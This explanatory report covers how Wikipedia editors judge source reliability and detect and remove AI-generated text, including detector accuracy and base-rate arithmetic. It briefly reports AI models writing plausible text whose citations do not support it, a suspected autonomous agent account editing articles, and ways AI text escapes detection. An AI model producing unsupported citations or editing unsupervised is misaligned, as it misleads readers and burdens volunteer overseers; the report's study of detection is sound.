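# How Wikipedia and similar communities judge whether sources are reliable when much of the web is written by AI

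## How Wikipedia decides what may be cited

Wikipedia is a free online encyclopedia that volunteers write and maintain. Anyone can edit a page, and the software keeps every earlier version and records who changed it and when. *Longitudinal Assessment of Reference Quality on Wikipedia* (Baigutanova, Myung and colleagues, 2023) reports that the English edition had 6,476,790 pages in March 2022.

The volunteers, known as editors, write the rules as well as the articles. The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts the site, leaves decisions about sources to them. When one decision drew protests in 2024, the Foundation replied that it "has not, and does not, intervene" in how the community classifies a source, according to Wikipedia's article *Perennial sources list*.

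Hundreds of thousands of people edit the English Wikipedia, but the interviewee in Asterisk's *the depths of wikipedians* estimated that about 300 take part in the long policy discussions that outsiders have in mind when they speak of Wikipedia deciding something. That was an offhand estimate, but if it is even roughly right, a very small group sets the rules for what everyone else may cite.

### Verifiability

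Wikipedia doesn't check editors' credentials, so an article's authority has to come from published work. The verifiability policy requires that readers be able to check that a statement comes from a reliable published source. Even an editor who is certain of a fact from first-hand knowledge must wait until a reliable source has published it. An earlier wording of the policy described the threshold for including material as "verifiability, not truth".

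Whoever adds or restores text is responsible for showing that a source supports it. Quotations, contentious statements about living or recently dead people, and anything another editor has challenged or is likely to challenge need an inline citation, which is a reference attached to the particular statement. The source must "directly support" the statement, which the policy defines as containing the information explicitly. If one newspaper gives a town's population for 1990 and another gives it for 2020, an editor may report both figures but may not combine them into a new theory of why the town declined, which Wikipedia forbids as original research.

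Editors may remove a statement that lacks such a citation, and nobody should restore it without one. Once someone has supplied a source in good faith, part of the burden shifts to anyone who still wants the statement removed. They have to name a specific fault, such as that the source is unreliable or does not support the claim.

These rules make an article's accuracy depend on its sources. If a newspaper prints a wrong date and an editor copies it, the article is wrong even though the editor followed the procedure. Verifiability guards against invention by contributors, but its only protection against error or invention by publishers is the requirement that sources be "reliable". Wikipedia editors often argue about what that word covers.

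### What editors look for in a source

Editors use the word "source" for a work (such as an article or a book), its author, the publication it appeared in, and the publisher of that publication. Any of the four can affect reliability. For example, a good newspaper can run a bad article, and a respected scholar can self-publish a careless book.

Editors look first for editorial control, meaning that someone other than the author checks the text before it is published, and they prefer more checking to less. The verifiability policy therefore excludes most self-published material, including content farms, personal blogs and forum posts. Self-published work by an established expert may be allowed if independent publishers have already published that person's work in the same field, but never as a source for claims about other living people.

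A record of corrections matters almost as much. Wikipedia editors look at how a newspaper responds to its mistakes. A published correction is evidence that somebody there checks, and that readers who complain get an answer. Mistakes do not disqualify a newspaper, since very good publications make them and sometimes retract whole articles.

Independence means distance from the subject. A company's website can establish where its head office is, but it is poor evidence of the quality of the company's products. Editors accept such sources for plain facts about their publishers, provided that the claims are not unduly self-serving and do not concern third parties. Sponsored articles are a particular problem because advertisers pay for text that looks like the independent reporting around it. An independent source need not be neutral. Reliable sources may express strong opinions, which editors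 attribute to whoever holds them.

Editors also judge whether a source suits the particular claim, and its general reputation doesn't help much with that. An established news organisation may be a good source for politics but a bad one for philosophy. A lightweight source is enough for a mundane, undisputed fact, while medical statements need much stronger ones. A surprising claim that major publications have not covered needs several high-quality sources.

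These tests apply to the people and procedures behind a text, regardless of whether a person or a machine wrote it. A machine-written news site with no editor fails on editorial control, just as a content farm with human writers does, but only if someone notices that it has no editor.

### From the talk page to a request for comment

Disagreements usually begin on an article's talk page, the discussion page attached to it. One editor removes a citation, another restores it, and the two argue over whether the source supports the sentence. Many disputes can be settled there. But the talk page is a bad place to settle whether a source is trustworthy in general, because the same source may support statements in thousands of other articles whose editors will never see the discussion.

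Editors can next turn to the reliable sources noticeboard, where anyone can ask whether a source is good enough for a given statement. Discussions there are informal. In a May 2023 thread (*Archive 404*, 2023), an editor asked whether an article could include a controversial remark that a notable person had made to a fringe outlet, if a reliable outlet later reported it. Someone replied within half an hour that the cited source is what matters, so if the BBC repeats the remark, the article can rely on the BBC. The next day another editor recalled that critics of the Daily Mail, a British tabloid, had accused it of fabricating quotations, which makes even its verbatim quotes suspect. A bot archives threads after five days without a reply, even if the question is unresolved.

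Editors can open a request for comment (RfC), which is a formal, advertised discussion, about a contested source on the noticeboard. A special tag keeps the bot from archiving the discussion early. When it ends, an experienced editor who took no part in it writes a closing statement stating what the participants agreed.

That statement is what Wikipedia means by consensus. It records a judgment of the arguments, not a count of the people on each side. The commercial consultancy Notabilias writes in *Who decides when a source is reliable?* (2026) that "nobody votes" and that the closer reads the arguments and writes down which ones held up. Three editors who document a newspaper's fabrications can prevail over ten who merely dislike it.

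A 2024 discussion of the Anti-Defamation League, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, illustrates what a closer has to do. It drew 120 editors over two months, with views ranging from full support to outright rejection. The outcome was a set of distinctions that counting votes could not have produced. According to *Perennial sources list*, editors could roughly rely on the organisation for antisemitism where Israel and Zionism were not concerned, but not for the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. They could use its database of hate symbols to show that a symbol exists, but not for the symbol's history.

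The method gives the closer considerable discretion, and critics complain that nobody knows who these volunteers are or how they are vetted. The critics have a point about the volunteers, but less of one about their reasoning, which anyone can read in a public archive. A closing statement can be overturned, though this normally takes a newer RfC. Editors who keep reopening a recently settled question without new evidence risk being accused of disruption.

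### The perennial sources list

By 2018 editors had argued about some publications so often that they began to keep a summary of the results, called the perennial sources list. The list has no authority of its own. Its main page, *Reliable sources/Perennial sources*, describes it as an information page that ranks below policies and guidelines, and refers readers in doubt to the underlying discussions.

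A source needs either one uninterrupted RfC at the noticeboard or two significant discussions to be added to Wikipedia's perennial sources list. According to the list's instructions, for a noticeboard thread that names the source in its heading to count as significant, most editors expect at least two participants to comment on the source's reliability. An entry can therefore rest on a hundred people's arguments or on a handful of remarks. Whoever writes the summary should put noticeboard RfCs above all other discussions, and otherwise give more weight to discussions that are newer, more detailed or better attended.

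Each entry carries a rating, of which there are five:

- **Generally reliable.** Editors may normally cite the source within its areas of expertise, and anyone who wants to exclude it entirely needs a strong argument. The news agency Agence France-Presse is an example.
- **No consensus.** Editors could not agree, or they accept the source only in some circumstances, so each use needs its own judgment. The perennial sources list puts the online magazine Salon here, with a note that editors consider it biased or opinionated.
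- **Generally unreliable.** Editors should normally avoid the source and never use it for information about a living person. Urban Dictionary has this rating in the perennial sources list because its users write all of it.
- **Deprecated.** An RfC has agreed on a general prohibition, with an exception for uncontroversial statements by the source about itself. Baidu Baike, a Chinese online encyclopedia, joined this group in 2020. According to the perennial sources list, most editors thought its standards very low and saw no evidence of fact-checking.
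- **Blacklisted.** The software refuses any edit that adds a link to the site, unless someone has approved that particular link. City-Data, one of a family of content farms that republish scraped text, is an example.

According to Wikipedia's deprecated sources page, blacklisting is a mechanism separate from the other four ratings and is usually used against spam, while editors can still technically add a deprecated source. A blacklisted site also keeps whichever other rating it has. Some publications have several ratings, divided by topic or date. One is the technology site CNET, which editors downgraded in 2023 after it published AI-generated articles.

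A source that is missing from the list has not been repeatedly disputed. It may be so good that nobody questioned it, so bad that nobody tried to use it, or limited to a niche subject. Editors who come across an unlisted source must use the general criteria, and perhaps ask at the noticeboard.

A great many sources are not on the list. Baigutanova and colleagues counted 356 web domains on it in September 2021. It had grown to 880 domains by November 2025, when *What did Elon change?* (Triedman and Mantzarlis, 2025) used it to compare Wikipedia's citations with those of Grokipedia, Elon Musk's AI-written encyclopedia. A single entry can cover many domains, and the one that includes City-Data covers 45.

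Even 880 is a tiny number compared with the size of the web. *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia* (2025) cites a finding that only 23% of English Wikipedia's articles referred to any source on the list. Triedman and Mantzarlis looked only at Wikipedia articles with a counterpart on Grokipedia and found that 41% cited at least one generally reliable source. Those articles drew about 69% of Wikipedia's page views, so the list is probably more useful for widely read articles than for obscure ones. They also note that editors do not strictly enforce the list.

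The list is also of limited use against machine-written sites, because its maintainers generally leave out any source that has no Wikipedia article, or at least a redirect, under its own name. A famous newspaper that starts publishing AI text will have one, but a site set up last month to collect advertising money almost certainly will not, however often contributors cite it.

### Where AI-generated text enters

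Contributors add AI-generated text to articles, which English Wikipedia now prohibits, according to IBTimes UK's *English Wikipedia Prohibits Editors From Using AI* (2026). Panellists quoted in Wiki Education's *Wikipedia in the age of generative AI* (2026) said that such text rarely corresponds to its citations. AI-generated text also appears in the cited sources. According to LaLIST's *Sites d'infos générés par IA* (2026), more than 30,000 references and footnotes on Wikipedia come from 2,187 French-language news sites that the French outlet Next had identified as largely AI-generated. AI-generated text can also appear in discussions about sources, where the editor closing a discussion may have to weigh a fluent argument that a chatbot wrote for someone who never opened the source.

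## Checking the text and citations that contributors add

Wikipedia editors can't check every source behind every new sentence, so they have to decide quickly which contributions need a closer look. Before chatbots, they could judge partly by the writing. Someone who wrote coherently and seemed familiar with the subject had probably read something about it, while a muddled paragraph was a reason to check the sources. Sage Ross, chief technology officer of Wiki Education, a nonprofit that helps students and academics edit Wikipedia, told a panel in September 2026 that AI "really breaks down those signals" because it is so good at producing plausible text. According to Wiki Education's summary of the panel, Ross also said that people promoting a product or cause once had to work at Wikipedia's neutral tone, which a chatbot can now produce on request.

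Editors can learn very little from a polished paragraph about whether its author read the works it cites. They look for other clues, but someone eventually has to open those works to check.

### Noticing suspicious text

In December 2023 several editors noticed crude early clues to AI writing: strange new articles shared phrases such as "stands as a testament", and some had a section explaining why the subject was important. This account comes from Le Fil IA's *Comment les éditeurs de Wikipédia font en sorte que l'encyclopédie reste rédigée* (2026), a French summary of an IEEE Spectrum interview with Ellia Lebleu. She co-founded WikiProject AI Cleanup, the volunteer group that grew out of these editors' early conversations. AI agents wrote the summary, and the site published it before any human had read it. According to 404 Media's *The Editors Protecting Wikipedia from AI Hoaxes*, the group's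 founders learned the style's catchphrases by reproducing it with ChatGPT.

Catchphrases have since become less useful for spotting AI text. By 2025 the volunteers were relying more on structure, such as too many groups of three, or sentences that deny one thing to assert another. One such sentence doesn't prove that AI wrote an article, since people write them too, but an article full of them is worth checking.

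Editors collect these clues on a page called "Signs of AI writing", which is advice rather than policy. The page advises against treating the signs themselves as the problem to fix. An editor who fixes the excessive boldface and broken markup without opening the sources may leave false statements in place and remove the clues that would have led others to them.

Anyone who suspects that a Wikipedia page contains AI-generated text can put a warning banner on it, with or without a reason. *Contextuality and Contradictions* (Morgenstern, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2026) collects all 11,882 of these banners from October 2024 to September 2026. About half came with a reason. Some editors named particular words or errors, while others said only that the text sounded like AI. Editors often treated enthusiasm and a promotional tone as signs of AI, whereas students in Vermont, whom the researchers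 surveyed for comparison, named neutrality and a lack of emotion. The researchers conclude that people often react to text that doesn't suit its setting. Noticing such text is useful in an encyclopedia, but human publicists write it too, and the study did not test whether the editors were right.

The number of tags is also a poor measure of how much AI text there is. Editors placed 2,717 in the fourteen months before December 2025 and 9,165 in the ten months that followed, but three people placed about 70% of the tags that the researchers could trace to an editor. The increase may be due as much to their activity as to the amount of AI text. The reasons editors gave for the tags also became shorter over time, and in later months a growing share only pointed to a community noticeboard, so later editors have to read the discussion there to learn what was wrong with the page.

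Wikipedia's edit filters compare each edit, as it arrives, with conditions that editors have set, and can log, tag, warn about or block an edit that meets them. A filter for possible AI-generated text has run since 5 December 2025, and one for citations that may have come from an AI tool has run since 16 September 2026. A match is a reason to check the edit, but it is weak evidence about whether the statement is accurate, because the filter doesn't compare the statement with the cited work.

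The paste warning of autumn 2026 is narrower. Text copied from a chatbot's window can carry hidden data about where it came from. If a contributor pastes a long enough passage with such data into Wikipedia's visual editor, a prompt offers to remove the passage. Contributors who choose to keep it are asked why. The tool recognises text from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot and DeepSeek, according to *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the cleanup work. The warning became the default on the English Wikipedia on 24 September 2026, and on the other language editions two weeks later.

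The hidden data is good evidence that the passage came from a chatbot, and using it doesn't require guessing from the style. But the prompt won't appear if someone retypes the text or passes it through a program that removes the data. The prompt also can't distinguish text a chatbot invented from a contributor's own paragraph in which a chatbot only corrected the spelling, which the rules allow. It may mainly help well-meaning newcomers who don't know there is a rule.

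### Looking at the contributor's other edits

Where there is one suspicious paragraph, there are usually others. WikiProject AI Cleanup's guide, as 林 describes it, recommends looking at the contributor's other recent additions and at the first version of the article. If many people have edited the article, the tool WikiBlame can find the edit that introduced a given passage. The page history shows which account made that edit, and a reviewer can then check everything else the account has added.

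Speed is one of the better clues that a contributor is using AI, because checking it doesn't require judging the writing style. Lebleu gave the example of a contributor who adds five articles of several thousand words each within five minutes. Nobody can research and write that fast, but a person could prepare the articles beforehand and post them together. The timing therefore justifies a check but doesn't prove that AI wrote the text.

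Some accounts may operate without a person. Adair (2026) reports in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* that a suspected bot called TomWikiAssist wrote several articles and edited others in early March 2026. Lebleu told Adair that an AI agent can run all day and cause far more disruption than a human editor can, even one using a chatbot.

In ordinary cases, the guide recommends talking to the contributor first, explaining the rules, and asking about AI use if there is doubt. Many of these contributors mean well. A new editor sees claims that seem accurate, with footnotes to respectable works, and may not realize that the works don't support the claims. If the contributor has added more text than one volunteer can check, the volunteer can report the case to a public noticeboard for AI problems, where others share the work.

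### Opening the sources

An editor checking a citation first finds out whether the cited work exists. A dead link doesn't prove that someone made the work up, since web pages disappear and people mistype titles and identification numbers. The editor has to rule out these explanations before accusing anyone. If the work exists, the editor opens it and looks for the statement it is cited for, since a work on the same general subject isn't enough.

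The article on *Estola albosignata*, a species of beetle, shows why the later steps matter. WikiProject AI Cleanup uses it as an example on its main page. Somebody had added AI-written paragraphs that cited works in German and French. The works existed, so an editor who checked only that would have let the paragraphs stand. Opening the works would have shown that they were off the subject and that the French one dealt with a different organism. The languages probably made the problem harder to catch, since few readers of an English article about an obscure beetle will work through a German paper to check one sentence.

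Editors can fix such an article by removing the paragraphs or finding works that do support them. They don't need to delete the article, since the beetle is real.

That mismatch was obvious once someone opened the sources. A source takes longer to check when it covers the right subject but lacks the particular fact, because the editor may have to read the whole work to be sure. Ross regards this as the typical failure of current models. Ross told the panel that they can state accurate facts and suggest relevant sources, but that AI "usually completely breaks down" when it has to match a statement with the work that supports it. Oliver Wunsch, an art historian at Boston College who spoke on the same panel, found at least one verification failure in every student text that the detector flagged. Wunsch also noticed that chatbots tend to cite free websites rather than authoritative books or paywalled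 scholarship, so even a citation that supports its statement may be weak.

One volunteer has built an AI tool that compares citations with the statements attached to them. It can pick out likely mismatches, but Lebleu says it also makes mistakes, so a person still has to read the source.

### What Wiki Education found in 178 articles

The best evidence on how often AI text fails this check comes from Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, published in January 2026. The organisation's programmes bring in about 19% of all new active editors on the English Wikipedia, and it can see what each of them writes. It ran all 3,078 new articles that participants had created since 2022 through Pangram, a commercial AI detector, which flagged 178, or just under 6%. All the flagged articles were created after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and the percentage flagged rose from term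 to term after that.

About half of Wiki Education's staff then spent a month of summer 2025 checking the 178 articles against their sources. They found invented citations in only 7% of the articles, about a dozen, though they had expected many. But more than two-thirds of the articles failed verification because they contained plausible sentences citing real and relevant works that did not contain the information. In most of the flagged articles, nearly every cited sentence failed.

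A program that checks whether each cited work exists would have caught about a dozen of these articles and passed the rest. Most of the edits that Wiki Education later reverted had looked acceptable on a quick read.

The staff checked only the articles that Pangram had flagged, so we don't know how often the other 2,900 fail verification. Human students also misread sources and misplace footnotes, and without that baseline we can't tell how much worse the AI text was. Still, it seems unlikely that a student who had read the sources would get nearly every citation wrong. The articles were also all by newcomers on organised programmes, who may use chatbots differently from experienced editors or paid promoters. They date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the models used to write them are now well out of date.

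Repairing the articles took far longer than writing them. Wiki Education staff moved recent articles back to private drafts, cut others down to a few lines, and proposed the worst for deletion. Other Wikipedia editors objected to several of the proposed deletions, although Wiki Education considered the content entirely fabricated.

From autumn 2025, Wiki Education ran its participants' edits through the AI detector Pangram almost as they made them, and emailed people whose text Pangram flagged. The detector raised 1,406 alerts in the second half of the year, 314 of them for live articles. The rest were mostly for early exercises and drafts. Bibliographies and outlines set off some false alarms. Only 5% of participants triggered an alert in a live article, compared with the 25% or so that Wiki Education had expected from the earlier trend.

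The organisation credits its training and emails, which probably did help. But the 25% is a projection, and there was no comparison group without the emails. Some participants may also have learned to disguise AI text. Wiki Education's follow-up, *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026), reports that the flagged share of student work had fallen to just above 10%, counting drafts and exercises as well as live articles. It also acknowledges that the organisation has no good way to measure how much AI text Pangram misses.

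### How much of the new text is AI-generated

Estimates for Wikipedia as a whole are fewer and harder to compare. Researchers at Princeton University judged about 5% of roughly 3,000 articles created on the English Wikipedia in August 2024 to be AI-generated. Some were on harmless subjects, and their creators had probably used AI only as an aid, while others promoted a business or a political interest. People still cite the figure, for instance in *TSM-Bench* (2026), a study of AI detectors on Wikipedia text, but the articles it covers are more than two years old.

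Later estimates are about 20% for late 2025 and 15 to 16% for early 2026, but they count drafts as well as new articles. A draft is a page not yet moved into the encyclopedia, often because a volunteer reviewer has to accept it first. One reviewer complained in 2025 of being "flooded non-stop with horrendous drafts". If AI text is more common in drafts than in articles, as that complaint suggests, part of the apparent rise from 5% to 20% comes from adding drafts to the count. The share for articles alone has very likely risen since 2024, but these estimates don't show by how much.

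The slight fall in early 2026 is even harder to interpret, because contributors may have used chatbots less or AI text may have become harder to recognise. None of the figures is an error rate, because articles containing AI text can be correct and those written by humans can be full of false citations.

### Repairing, tagging or deleting

An editor who finds a failed citation can often fix the problem immediately by removing the statement, replacing the source, or rewriting the sentence to match the source. The editor can instead add a banner that warns readers until someone else fixes it. Deleting a whole page normally takes about a week of discussion, while a chatbot can produce another page in seconds.

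That imbalance led to a new rule in August 2025. According to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles*, editors gave administrators the power to delete certain AI-generated articles without the usual discussion. (Administrators are experienced editors with extra powers, such as deleting pages and blocking accounts.) The rule, known as G15, covers pages that plainly came from a model and that no human reviewed. An administrator needs to see evidence that a person who had read the page would hardly have left in:

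- phrases that a chatbot addressed to its user, such as "Here is your Wikipedia article on";
- stray technical markup from a chatbot;
- citations to works that don't exist, or that make no sense for the subject.

The threshold for speedy deletion is deliberately high. 林 reports that a detector's score, however high, is not a valid basis for it. A single bad citation is not enough either, and the nominator must first rule out innocent causes such as a typo. The page's creator can contest the nomination on the talk page and ask for a review if the page is deleted.

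These standards protect honest contributors, but they also mean that G15 doesn't cover the fault that Wiki Education found most often. An article that cites only real sources on the right subject shows none of the signs that allow deletion under G15, even if those sources support hardly any of its sentences. Lebleu made a related point in August 2025, calling speedy deletion a "band-aid" because less blatant AI articles still stay up for a week while editors discuss them.

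By June 2026 Wikipedia's editors had adopted a guideline on presumptive removal of AI-generated content. Once there is a finding that someone has a history of AI use, other editors may undo a whole series of that person's edits without checking each one, provided that the contributor is blocked for AI use, is inactive (no more than five edits to articles in the past 30 days), or has disclosed the AI use and agreed to a cleanup, or that a noticeboard discussion has approved the removal. A blocked contributor must first have had time to appeal, usually about a week. The edits must also match, in timing and pattern, others that editors have judged very likely to be AI-generated. The guideline treats edits from before 30 November 2022, the day ChatGPT was released, as very unlikely to be AI text.

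The same guideline covers articles that the contributor wrote essentially alone. An editor adds a notice, and if nobody removes it within five days, an administrator checks the conditions and deletes the page.

Normally, anyone who wants a sourced statement removed must name a specific fault in it. Under presumptive removal, the contributor's record is enough, and any editor who wants to restore the text must first check all of it against the sources and take responsibility for it. Some good text will be lost. Up to a third of the articles in Wiki Education's flagged group did not fail verification, and a sweep of that group would have removed those too. The argument for accepting this loss is that half an organisation's staff needed a month to sort 178 articles, and volunteers can't do that for every prolific chatbot user.

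### The ban on AI-written article text

Speedy deletion and presumptive removal apply to text already on the site. The English Wikipedia also has rules on whether contributors may use AI to write at all, which editors adopted in two steps. The first was a guideline adopted on 24 November 2025, about three months after the speedy deletion rule. Its text, as Willison (2025) recorded it, contained little more than a warning against using large language models (the AI models behind chatbots) to create new articles from scratch. It did not cover AI-written additions to existing articles, even ones ten paragraphs long. Many editors saw it as a placeholder.

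Lebleu, who edits as Chaotic Enby, proposed a replacement with help from WikiProject AI Cleanup. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* dates its adoption to 20 March 2026 and quotes an explanation that AI-related reports to administrators had been multiplying and "editors were being overwhelmed". The community had previously been divided on the issue. Lebleu's impression was that "cautious optimism" had been turning into "genuine worry", according to *AI ban, newspapers disrupt archiving; and antisemitism complaints* (Bluerasberry, Bri and colleagues, 2026), an article in Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper.

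Quartz reports the count as 40 to 2, and others report 44 to 2. Adair mentions only a discussion among more than 40 editors, which fits both. The difference did not affect the outcome, because the closer does not count votes. With either count, support was nearly unanimous among the few dozen people who took part.

Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models prohibits contributors from using these models to generate or rewrite article content, with two exceptions. Contributors may use a model to translate an article from another language's Wikipedia, under separate rules. They may also have a model suggest edits to their own writing and adopt some after review, as long as the model adds no content of its own. According to Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026), the guideline first allowed "refinements", but within a week the wording changed to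 "basic copyedits". The new wording makes it harder to justify having a model rework a paragraph as polishing. Even light editing carries a risk, since a model can change a sentence's meaning so that the source no longer supports it.

The guideline also bars editors from sanctioning someone for style alone, because some people naturally write like a chatbot. Editors should consider whether the text complies with the content policies and what else the person has recently added. In practice, they still have to open the sources to do this.

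### Whether the ban is too harsh

In 2023 the community considered a ban and found it too harsh, because AI saved contributors time. Richard Knipel, an editor who had used ChatGPT to draft an article a week after its release, was among those who feared that Wikipedia was losing its early boldness and resisting change by reflex. People who held this view would let contributors use AI if they disclosed it and checked the result.

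The ban's opponents have a better case than its easy passage may suggest. Wikipedia already forbids statements that their sources don't support, whoever wrote them. If a contributor checks every sentence of an AI draft against the cited works, readers get the same article a slower writer would have produced, and the ban has only slowed the contributor down. The ban may also lead people to hide their use of AI. One of its few opponents argued that it rewards people for lying about how they wrote something, which would deprive other editors of a useful warning.

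Supporters reply that few contributors are this careful. One of them, the editor NicheSports, wrote that almost nobody reviews AI text well enough, though most people who use it believe they do. Wikipedia's essay on large language models adds that pasting in AI text is unfair to other editors. Contributors are supposed to put in real effort so that others don't have to "clean up after them", but pasting AI text shifts that effort to whoever checks it. Wiki Education's experience supports this, as its staff concluded that verifying an AI-written article takes far longer than researching and writing one from scratch.

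The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether anyone can tell, with reasonable effort, which contributors have done the checking. To find out, Wiki Education staff remove text that Pangram flags in a live article and ask the participant who added it to quote, for each claim, the source passage that supports it. The text may return if the participant can do so. This is fairer than a flat ban, but it depends on paid staff, a licensed detector and students supervised by a teacher. Volunteers dealing with an anonymous account have none of these, so a simple rule is easier for them to defend.

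The ban also lets contributors use AI for most of the tasks it does well. Wiki Education asked students in seven classes to report on their use of AI in autumn 2025. In 87% of the 102 responses, students called it helpful for tasks such as finding gaps in an article or locating sources. None reported using it to draft text, although students who knew the rules had some reason not to say so if they had.

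David Lovett, a veteran editor who writes a newsletter about Wikipedia, told Adair that the rule isn't strict enough. Another veteran, Barkeep49, praised it because Wikipedians care about having humans write their encyclopedia, a reason that would still hold if AI models made fewer errors.

Newer models could overcome the objection about accuracy. *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, said in June 2026 that newer models fabricate less but that the problem was still "very, very bad". Ross and Wunsch reported much the same about citations that September. These are impressions, however, and the only large count of failed citations comes from articles that students wrote by mid-2025. Editors could find out whether the main reason for the ban still holds if somebody repeated Wiki Education's check on text from late-2026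 models and compared the results with human-written articles.

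## Telling whether a published source is machine-written

A cited article can exist, support the sentence and pass every other check an editor makes on a contributor's text, but still be worthless as a source because a chatbot wrote it and nobody at the publication checked whether it was true. An editor who suspects this has to examine the article itself, usually without being able to see how the publication produced it.

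### The rule on machine-written sources

According to Wikipedia's essay on large language models, works created by these models "are not reliable sources". Editors may cite such a work only if a reliable outlet with rigorous oversight published it and they can verify that the outlet checked its accuracy. Editors normally assume that a good newspaper checked an article before printing it, but once they know that a model wrote the article, they need some evidence of the checking.

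Such evidence is rare, because newspapers seldom describe how they checked a particular article. The editor also can't apply the rule without knowing that a model was involved.

It is often easier to find out whether anyone checks a site's articles than who or what wrote them. If nobody checks them, editors can reject the site without deciding whether AI wrote them.

### Checking the publication

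A sensible first step is to check whether a site's writers can be traced elsewhere, for instance through earlier work for other publications, because bylines can be invented. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) describes an outlet called Argonaut that turned out to be entirely AI-generated. The reporters named in its bylines were invented, and the researchers could find no details about any of the staff. Failing to trace a writer isn't proof, since some reporters are new and others have good reasons to use a pseudonym, but those explanations become hard to believe if a site has ten writers and none has ever appeared anywhere else.

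Editors can also compare the number of articles a site publishes with the size of its staff. If four named writers publish 120 articles a day, each would have to report and write 30, which nobody can do. Editors first have to exclude agency stories and press releases, because ordinary newspapers reprint a lot of both. A low output is weak evidence that people wrote the articles, because the owner of an automated site can publish more slowly.

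A change of owner is a reason to look at a publication again. CNET's reputation began to decline when Red Ventures bought it in 2020, according to AleksandarK in *CNET Demoted to Untrusted Sources by Wikipedia Editors Due to AI-Generated Content*. Owners differ widely in how much AI text they publish. Russell and colleagues ran an AI detector that flagged more than 15% of the articles from Boone Newsmedia and from CherryRoad Media, but under 1% of those from Hearst. Sometimes a publication closes and somebody buys its lapsed web address and publishes new text there under the old name. Archived copies of the site will usually show when the content changed.

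Corrections are harder to fake than bylines. An editor can look for a record of corrections going back several years. They can also report an obvious error and see whether anyone fixes it, since an unattended site has nobody to do so.

Editors can't rely on newspapers to disclose AI use. Russell and colleagues read 200 articles that the detector had flagged, each from a different newspaper, and only seven disclosed AI use. Of the 200 newspapers, 186 had no public policy on AI, twelve allowed it under stated conditions, and two prohibited it. An editor can therefore conclude almost nothing from a newspaper's silence about AI, and little more from a policy against it.

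An editor can easily check for word-for-word copying by searching for a distinctive sentence and seeing whether an older page contains it. This search finds nothing if a model has reworded the whole article, but the new version often presents the facts in the same order and repeats any mistakes in the original.

Quotations and basic facts are worth tracing back to the publication's sources. In June 2024 an editor brought a Times of India article to Wikipedia's reliable sources noticeboard (*Reliable sources/Noticeboard/Archive 442*, 2024). The article misidentified a billionaire who had given cash to new graduates in Massachusetts as the investor Charlie Munger, who had died the year before. The donor was Robert Hale Jr., who runs a telecommunications company, and the report that the article referred to didn't mention Munger.

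The editor who raised it suspected a hallucination, a false statement made up by an AI model. Another, GreenC, thought it more likely that a person had deliberately swapped in a famous name and invented the students' quotations. A third, Chess, complained that editors on the noticeboard used "AI" as a buzzword for any article that made no sense, and said the newspaper had been fabricating content since before AI. They never settled what had written the article, but they didn't need to in order to judge it, because under either explanation the newspaper had printed a falsehood that a quick look at the original report would have exposed.

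Some of these signs will become less useful as models improve. Bungled names and invented quotations should become rarer, so their absence will be weaker evidence that a person took care over the article. Biographies and photographs of imaginary reporters are already easy to produce. The signs most likely to last are those a site's owner can't generate: reporters who have worked for other publications, a record of corrections from before chatbots, and confirmation from the people quoted. These also take the longest to check, and editors won't check them for every footnote.

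### What an AI detector can add

An AI detector is a classifier that estimates whether an AI model wrote a text. An editor pastes in the body of an article, without menus and captions, and gets back a score or a label. Pangram, which Wiki Education uses, gives a likelihood from 0 to 100% and labels the text human-written, AI-generated or mixed.

The best detectors are now very accurate on standard tests. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, tried several on 36,427 documents from 24 public collections. Pangram 4.1 caught 97% of the fully AI-generated texts, and so did Gemini 4 Carbon, a general-purpose Google model that the researchers had simply asked for its judgment. Of 9,687 English texts that people had written, Pangram flagged none and Gemini flagged one. (One of the study's authors works for Pangram.)

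General-purpose models also list the passages that led to their verdict, which lets an editor judge the reasons. The researchers put the cost of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol at $27 per thousand documents, so a volunteer could check a hundred articles from a suspicious site for less than $3.

Performance on recent news is less certain. Desai and colleagues tested the models on 812 news articles that were published after all the models were released and that Pangram had labelled human. Gemini 4 Carbon flagged 0.5% of them as AI-written, and other leading models flagged up to 5%. Some of the flagged articles may be AI text that Pangram missed, since nobody knows for certain who wrote them.

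Detectors do worst on short texts, and some are nearly useless outside English. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the free detector Binoculars caught only 15% of the AI text in a multilingual test. Translation can hide AI text even from a good detector. When Russell and colleagues machine-translated 300 English articles into 12 languages, Pangram's scores fell by 13% on average, and translation removed far more AI flags than it added. Desai and colleagues cite a July 2026 finding by the research group Epoch AI that detectors also sometimes miss AI text that imitates a real author.

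More fundamentally, most detectors judge the prose, while a Wikipedia editor cares about where the facts came from. A reporter may attend a council meeting, take notes and have a model turn them into an article. The prose is AI-generated, but the reporter gathered the facts firsthand. Somebody else may ask a chatbot what happened at the meeting and rewrite the answer in their own words. That article is a far worse source, but a detector that looks only at prose will probably label it human-written.

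Desai and colleagues asked models to judge a text's ideas separately from its prose. When people had written up AI-generated ideas in their own words, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 identified the ideas as AI-generated in 98% of the texts. But there were only 50 such texts, and they were stories, so it isn't clear that the method would work on news. The same model recognised AI prose in 81% of the texts that combined it with human ideas, compared with 97% of fully AI-generated ones. No detector can show whether somebody checked the facts after a text was generated.

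### How often a flag is right

Even an accurate detector can be wrong about many of the sources it flags if few of the sources it checks are machine-written.

Suppose a detector flags 95% of machine-written sources and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. If editors run 20,000 sources through it and 1,000 (5%) are machine-written, it flags 950 of those and 190 of the other 19,000. About 83% of its 1,140 flags are therefore correct.

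If only 0.5% of the sources, or 100, are machine-written, a detector with the same error rates as before catches 95 of them and wrongly flags 199 of the other 19,900. Only 95 of its 294 flags, or about 32%, are then correct.

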